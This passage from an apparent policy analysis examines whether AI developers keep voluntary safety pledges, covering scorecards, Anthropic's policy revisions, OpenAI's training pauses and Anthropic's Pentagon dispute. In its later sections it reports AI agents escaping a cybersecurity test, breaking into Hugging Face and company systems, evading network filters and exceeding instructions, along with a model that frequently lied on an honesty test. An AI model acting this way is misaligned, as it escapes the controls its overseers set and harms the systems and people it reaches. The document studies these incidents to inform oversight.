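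The risk assessment grades are more useful here because they cover tests that companies actually ran. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm. Reviewers also found almost no truly independent checks on the companies' test results.

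The table covers the nine developers in the index and four more companies that appear in both of the other scorecards. A dash means the index didn't grade the company.

| Developer | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: text of the framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) | Published |
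| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) | Published |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) | Published |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) | Published |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | Published |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | Published |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | Published |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | Published |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) | Published |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No framework | D- (0.88) | Signed, not published by June 2026 |
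| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.33) | Signed, not published by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | No framework | D- (0.87) | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.47) | Did not sign |

### Were the early signers already careful?

The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing business practices fitted the commitments better, so the gap may not show that early signers took the pledge more seriously.

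Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, matches the scores more closely than the signing date does. The forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored 37 percent, below the September average. This suggests that signing early wasn't what mattered, though one company is weak evidence. The forum may have helped its members, since it publishes reports meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, or its members may just have had more to publish.

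The method could also have credited companies for work done before they signed. Part of the search for evidence covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures. A policy published that March could therefore have earned points for a promise made in July.

To find out what signing changed, researchers would need scores from before the pledge and a comparison group of similar developers that didn't sign. None of the scorecards has such a group. Wang and colleagues scored only signers of the White House commitments, and all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had signed at Seoul. The index includes two developers that didn't sign at Seoul, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but both are Chinese and had signed the Chinese commitments. It would be worthwhile to score xAI and Mistral, which didn't sign the White House commitments,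 on the same 30 indicators, though two companies are too few to support firm conclusions.

### How the predictions fare

The scorecards mostly fit the prediction that signing a pledge is a poor guide to a company's conduct when signing requires no sacrifice. Companies that signed the White House commitments scored from 13 to 83 percent. In the index, companies that signed the Seoul commitments ranked both first and last, and Alibaba, which hadn't signed, did better than xAI and Mistral, which had.

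The seven Seoul signers in the index averaged 1.45, against 0.67 for the two companies that hadn't signed. But the top four are all large American developers, so the gap may have more to do with where companies are based than with what they signed. Reviewers also gave some credit for signing itself, slightly raising the grades of companies that had signed safety commitments but had no framework. These data can't rule out a modest benefit from signing.

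There is better evidence that companies mostly keep promises that take little effort, that outsiders can easily check, or that match what they already planned to do. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework, but according to the index, even the companies with the best frameworks hadn't run the more demanding trials.

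Bounties for reporting faults fit this pattern less well. They are public and shouldn't cost a large technology company much, yet half of the White House signers scored zero on them, so low cost and visibility evidently aren't enough to make companies keep a pledge. The scorecards don't record how many months of delay or how much revenue a company accepted for safety, so only individual cases can show whether companies keep promises that require large sacrifices.

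The prediction that companies are worst at keeping promises outsiders can't check is still untested. Weight security scored lowest of the eight White House commitments, which fits the prediction, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for public evidence, so a hidden practice was bound to score badly whether or not the company had kept its word. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade spending on weight security because companies so rarely disclose it.

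### Have the graders become stricter?

Human rights monitors seem to have become stricter over the decades, and the same could happen with AI grades, even over a few months.

Eight of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index were also in the previous edition, from Winter 2025. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades than before, and only Meta improved. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, which gave reviewers new reasons to mark companies down. It also added a reviewer, Robert Trager, who had co-written one of the studies of audience costs.

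Reviewers also received a summary of what new US state laws require. The institute offered it only as background, but reviewers may give a company less credit for a practice once they know a law requires it. The scale was supposed to be absolute, so some of the drops in grades may reflect real changes in the companies' conduct. To find out how much of the change came from the companies, the same reviewers would have to grade the old evidence again.

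SaferAI's rating method changed more obviously. In 2024 it gave companies credit for anything they had published, including research papers, but the later study counted only the frameworks. A company's score could therefore fall even if the company had changed nothing. Wang and colleagues have scored companies only once, so their results can't be distorted in this way.

Stricter grading isn't always a mistake, though, because safeguards that were adequate for a model in 2024 may not be adequate for a much more capable one in 2026. Human rights abuses differ in this respect, since a beating did as much harm in 2005 as in 1980. To separate a company's conduct from their own rising expectations, graders could also track a few facts that mean the same thing every year, such as whether a safety report was available on the day a model was released.

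### Objections to the grades

Some developers' accounts of how they kept the White House commitments differ from the scores. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for reporting, but counted only information that went beyond public documents as sharing. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for reporting security faults. The researchers gave it no point because they found no statement that the programme covered its AI systems.

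Meta and Salesforce may have a case, because the commitments didn't define these terms and nobody had the job of interpreting them.

Companies also have a reason not to write more down, because detailed promises can create legal liability. A cautious company with good internal practices may therefore score worse than a careless one with a long document. Stelling and colleagues accept this possibility, but think companies should document these practices publicly and that the purpose of a framework is to make companies answerable for them. Their reply is fair if the score is used to judge the framework, but less so if readers use it to rank companies by safety.

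Other rankings give different results. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's firmer wording and to the other ratings' coverage of research and reports on particular models.

Scorecards that agree don't always confirm each other independently. The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. One of those reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but outsiders can't check whether one or two severe reviewers lowered a company's grade, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

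Other critics think a good ranking makes the winner look better than it is. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, objects that Anthropic came first while facing questions over whether its technology had helped target a school in Iran, in a strike that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system. The index's reviewers also criticised the company's military work, but this was only one of 37 indicators, and Anthropic needed only a C+ to rank first.

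The graders also depend heavily on what companies tell them. Anthropic, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented most of the specific measures in its framework, and the institute says it can't verify such claims independently. Accounts from whistleblowers and investigative journalists are the nearest equivalents to the shadow reports that campaigners send the torture committee. The institute accepted these accounts, but Wang and colleagues left them out.

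## Cases in which AI developers weakened or missed a pledge

Scorecards grade what a company has published by a certain date, so they can miss that the company rewrote a promise the month before. To find those cases, someone has to compare the old text with the new one, and both with what the company did.

The cases fall into four types. A breach is conduct that violates the text in force. A delay is doing what the text requires, but late. An open revision is a change to the text that the company announces, and an unannounced revision is one that it doesn't.

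### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stronger safeguards than the last against misuse and theft of model weights. It put its own models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help.

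Anthropic promised in its scaling policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. The company called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

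Anthropic could depart from the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival did not qualify. Even in an emergency, the company would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as it could. In a footnote on judging whether a model was dangerous, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

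Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic expected most changes to be small.

### Changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic broadened the exception to its safety pledge in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that version 2 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required a rogue state, since a careless competitor was enough. The clause was in a footnote, and many people still believed that the promise to pause was binding.

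The same revision followed an internal check on how well Anthropic had kept its first policy. In its public changelog, Anthropic reported four lapses, which it said posed minimal risk. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new policy allowed six months between tests instead of three.

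In May 2025 Anthropic amended another footnote, this one to its level 3 rules for protecting model weights. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the company had to stop. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Later that month it put level 3 safeguards into effect for the first time.

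Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version with the amended footnote, still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

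Anthropic's own plans can differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. For a model that could help a team of experts make weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, it recommends that the industry have security roughly good enough to keep out state-backed thieves. Its own plan is to apply its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

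Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it couldn't make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

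In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and the strictest security it might need was impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

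Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match them before going ahead. It does not promise to wait when a close competitor is careless. It says this is the situation it is preparing for, and it is also the one in which waiting would hurt it most.

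In exchange, the company committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it can miss without breaking a promise. It has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards.

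### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' answer

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety pledge, thinks the old version was doing harm. According to Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, he described enormous pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he didn't want the company to keep working under it.

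He also says he never expected such policies to make one company stop alone. He hoped they would push staff to build safeguards quickly and give governments something to turn into law. He thinks companies that care about safety plan better without promises they may come to regret, and that other companies will drop their promises as soon as keeping them becomes burdensome. He accepts that Anthropic let people think the commitment was firmer than it was.

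Critics reply that a company needs no promise to do what it would choose to do anyway. They argue that the promise to pause mattered only if Anthropic someday did not want to pause, and that the company removed it before then. Some critics said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

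The pressure Karnofsky describes is also a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That would have removed much of the temptation to fudge the answer, though it would not have solved the problem of careless competitors.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report won't cause the outcry that breaking a promise to pause would have. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports.

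Karnofsky argues persuasively that Anthropic's old promise would probably not have held. If he is right, outsiders could infer much less from it about the company's future conduct than Anthropic's 2023 description suggested. The policy did lead Anthropic to put effort into the level 3 safeguards it required, but the part that would have required the company to stop failed.

### Clauses about competitors at other companies

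In its first safety framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take further precautions, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

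OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a revised version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions narrow the clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

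The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally, even though Meta had worded its promise firmly. The institute's reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported being able to slow or pause AI, but only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms that each could verify.

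Each clause seems reasonable by itself, but together they could let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest, because they allow each company to lower its safeguards once a competitor has. In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries keep their tariffs low because each threatens to raise them if the other cheats. A similar threat doesn't work against a careless AI developer, which has little reason to mind if its competitors become careless too.

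### OpenAI's 20 percent and the dispute over a coding model

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", research on how to control AI much smarter than people. The work was to take four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. People familiar with the team then told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

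OpenAI probably breached its computing pledge, but this is hard to prove. The pledge's four-year period had not ended, and OpenAI could argue that other teams' safety work counted toward it. Although the pledge specified a number, only OpenAI could see how much computing power it had and who used it, so outsiders had to rely on accounts from people who had left the company.

Another dispute at OpenAI was over wording. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

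OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the text was not ambiguous. OpenAI's reading leaves the requirement with little force, because the safeguard depends on a test that the company can't reliably run. Chayes and Chayes would recognise this kind of dispute over wording from trade law, but nobody had the job of settling this one, as a panel can in a trade dispute.

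Adler had also found that the April 2025 rewrite narrowed a requirement to test fine-tuned models, meaning versions with extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI left this out of its list of changes.

### Late documents at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published no safety documentation until mid-April, when it issued a short model card. Google described the first release as experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The Seoul commitments include openness but set no deadline for reports on particular models, so the delay was only arguably a breach. It still mattered because people were using the model for weeks before outsiders had any safety documentation to examine.

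A similar case came up in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for harder reasoning. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new risk evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, tracks broken and altered safety policies. It asked Google whether it had published a model card for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations and found the model safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If Google did test the model before launch, it kept its promise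 to evaluate and only disclosed the testing late, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

xAI's record is worse. At the Seoul deadline in February 2025 it produced only a draft framework, which consisted largely of placeholders. The draft promised a revised version within three months, but xAI missed that date too and published the fuller framework in August.

The August version set an unusually clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to think are false. Gallagher reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later, with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can write and run code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the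 limit.

### Reservations and withdrawals

States adjust their promises too, mostly when they join a treaty. In *Qualified Ratification* (2007), Neumayer found that liberal democracies attached more reservations to human rights treaties than other states did. That fits Hathaway's argument about domestic enforcement, since a dictator who plans to ignore a clause doesn't need an exemption from it. *Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky, 2020) compared individual treaty provisions and found that states were more likely to attach reservations to those that imposed strong, precise obligations and required domestic action.

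Both findings have counterparts among AI developers. Anthropic rewrote its promise and explained why at length, while xAI left its limit in place and released a model that exceeded it. Someone who counted only changes of text would judge Anthropic less reliable than xAI, which seems wrong. Developers have also attached their exceptions to the most demanding clause in the frameworks, the one about stopping.

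A state usually makes its reservation when it ratifies a treaty, so other governments know from the start what it has accepted. AI companies instead made the broad promise, took credit for it, and added the exception later.

Withdrawal is the closer parallel, and it is rare in human rights treaties. In May 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, because complaints from prisoners on death row were holding up executions. It rejoined the same day with a reservation that excluded those prisoners. The committee rejected the reservation in 1999, and the government left for good in 2000. The government had accepted the protocol for years and objected only when it interfered with something the government wanted to do. But it had to give notice, and the committee could refuse the exception, whereas Anthropic's own board could approve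 one.

### Cheap talk, learning or pressure from rivals

If a pledge was cheap talk, the company is likely to have done little to prepare to keep it. If a company revised its pledge because it learned something, it is likely to be able to say what it learned, and some of its changes are likely to make the rules stricter. Pressure from rivals is likely to show in the pledge's text, as conditions about what other developers do, or in the timing of releases. The table gives the explanation that best fits each case, though several cases fit more than one.

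| Case | Type | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tests three days late, 2024 | Delay, then an open revision of the deadline | Learning |
| Anthropic: fewer kinds of thief covered, May 2025 | Open revision | Learning, or a standard it could not meet in time |
| Anthropic: promise to pause dropped, February 2026 | Open revision | Pressure from rivals, with some learning |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI: conditions about competitors, 2025 | Open revisions | Pressure from rivals |
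| OpenAI: less testing of fine-tuned models, April 2025 | Unannounced revision | Unclear |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of computing power | Probable breach | Cheap talk, or a change of priorities |
| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed breach | Pressure from rivals |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | Delays | Pressure from rivals |
| xAI: framework six months late | Delay | Cheap talk |
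| xAI: limit on dishonesty | Breach, though xAI disputes it | Cheap talk |

Pressure from rivals is most convincing as an explanation when the company had accepted some burden under the earlier version of its pledge, as Anthropic had. It is less convincing when a company published late, because writing a model card takes days and a developer that can train a frontier model can find someone to write one before the launch. The explanation is easy to accept because companies offer it themselves and it sounds better than the alternatives.

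### Did the wording loosen when it began to bind?

The fourth prediction drawn from earlier research was that developers would loosen a threshold, or add exceptions to it, as their models approached it. Anthropic provides the best test because it logs its revisions. It narrowed its security standard in the same month that the standard first applied, and this timing supports the prediction.

If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk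 of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

OpenAI's clause also fits, though less closely. Two months before adding it, the company had said its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

Learning would be the better explanation if companies had tightened their rules about as often as they loosened them. Anthropic did tighten some of its rules. It added new thresholds in March 2025, and in April 2026 it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, and most of the changes since February were clarifications or additions. Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

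Anthropic's rules became stricter about reporting and oversight, but looser about when it must stop or meet a standard it hasn't yet reached. The prediction from human rights treaties therefore holds for the most demanding promises, but not for the framework as a whole. Even after dropping a promise to pause, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

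### The cases nobody collected

This section lists known failures, so it can't show how common failure is. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project look for broken promises, and journalists report them, but a company that publishes its model card on time doesn't make news. The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral either. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns.

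Suppose developers had made 200 specific promises and critics had documented ten breaches. If outsiders could check all 200, the failure rate would be 5 percent. If they could check only 20, the rate would be 50 percent among those 20 and unknown for the rest. Nobody has counted how many of the developers' actual promises outsiders can check, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

The list also over-represents companies that publish a lot. Four of Anthropic's lapses are public because Anthropic reported them, and critics could find the change to its security footnote because the company keeps old versions of the document online. DeepSeek has never published a framework, so the list can't include a breach of one. Human rights researchers had the same problem when more open governments looked more abusive.

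Looking only at failures is especially misleading for the fourth prediction, because anyone searching for promises that companies loosened under pressure will find some. For a fairer test, researchers could collect every version of all twelve published frameworks and have readers who don't know which models were about to be released mark each change as stricter or looser. The researchers could then check whether the looser changes cluster just before a model reaches a threshold.

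## Cases in which AI developers bore a cost for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have given up more for safety than they would if they treated safety pledges purely as publicity. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its best models, and Anthropic kept a model off general sale and lost a military contract.

A large cost is evidence of a developer's good intentions only if a careless company would not have borne it too. A cost that even a careless company would bear to avoid a lawsuit, for example, is not a costly signal of intent.

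### The idea of costly signals in AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They added two kinds of signal to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. The sender bears instalment costs over time, as with yearly inspections. It bears reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, depending on what it does.

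"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 report that Helen Toner co-wrote, uses Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as one example of a developer giving something up for safety. Anthropic had a version ready before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until the following March, saying it did not want to speed up a race. It was not bound by a pledge or responding to an incident. Anthropic may have lost the chance to own the world's best-known chatbot, but hardly anyone foresaw how popular chatbots would be, so the company probably expected to lose much less. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the report's criticism of his company.

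*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the problem of "fakeability", meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it advertises. A pause in training is much easier to fake than a lost contract, because outsiders can't see what a company's computers are doing. An article by Daniels, summarised in CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), later applied the idea of costly signals to President Biden's executive order on AI, but most of the evidence on companies is from 2026.

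### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

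Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not say how much money they cost. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is an ongoing cost that OpenAI will bear for as long as it runs the system.

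The pause did not stop smaller training runs, other research or work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause, on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. It warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Paying customers notice such interruptions, which makes them harder to fake than a pause.

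Before the August pause, OpenAI had pledged in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards that level required. The pause was the closest any developer came in 2026 to keeping an expensive promise.

But OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. It could argue that setting those controls amounted to specifying the safeguards, which would end the duty to halt. The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's leaders. They had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and in August they were still rewriting it.

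The timing of the pause is better evidence of good intent. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival did not. OpenAI also did not announce that it was using the clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless.

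A company indifferent to safety would still have had good reasons to do much of this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents had also compromised part of the company's internal research infrastructure, and any business would stop programs that were attacking its own computers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Toner called the pause a positive sign, but it is hard to tell how much of it OpenAI would have done out of self-interest alone.

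### The broader pause in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, according to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

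OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision to halt development came on 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted about six days instead of eleven.

The September pause covered more work than the August one, and the breach behind it seems to have been minor. A careless company could have fixed the filter and told nobody. OpenAI had explained beforehand why it believed the training was safe, on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet. It stopped when that assumption proved false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar, small-scale case from earlier in the summer, when the company suspended its own staff's access to a model built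 for long tasks because the model was failing in ways the company's tests had missed.

Public embarrassment may also have influenced the September decision. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites, and Condon describes pressure from lawmakers for a slowdown. But the White House was not demanding one, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

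During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, so it has not yet made a firm promise, but outsiders can ask for this documentation the next time it resumes training.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

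In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and did not put it on general sale. It gave access to about fifty organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict who could buy the model. No public disaster had forced the restriction either, which makes it more informative than a pause that followed a break-in. Outsiders could also easily check the restriction, since most of them could not buy the model.

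It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. It was short of computing power that spring and might have struggled to serve a large, expensive model to everyone. The restriction also brought it a lot of publicity. Even a company with no concern for the public might have feared being blamed for a wave of hacking. OpenAI restricted access to its own cybersecurity model a week later, which could mean that both companies were being careful or that both had commercial reasons.

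Anthropic also appeared to be ahead of its competitors at the time. Under the policy it had adopted in February, it still promises to delay in some situations, including when it is clearly ahead. The Mythos release is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a careless competitor were selling an equally capable model.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Early in 2026, it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's contracts with the Pentagon had never included either use.

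Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk", which would bar military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth carried out his threat.

Anthropic could bear to lose the contract, which was worth at most 1.4 percent of a year's revenue at the rate the company had reported that month. The label was far more dangerous, and Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In March, a federal judge blocked much of what the government had done, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused.

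Anthropic's refusal to sign passes the signalling test better than the other cases. The company knew the threatened penalty beforehand, it could have avoided it by signing, and outsiders could see what happened. OpenAI showed that another choice was available when it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected.

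Anthropic gained something from the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend, and many AI researchers, whom the company needs to recruit, approved. But Anthropic is very unlikely to have expected these gains to make up for a possible loss of billions.

The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will defend particular limits on how customers use its models, but much weaker evidence that it would stop building a model. Three days before the deadline, the company had dropped its promise to pause.

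### Promises that depend on everyone else

By late 2026 the leading developers were willing to talk about slowing down, provided their competitors did too. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

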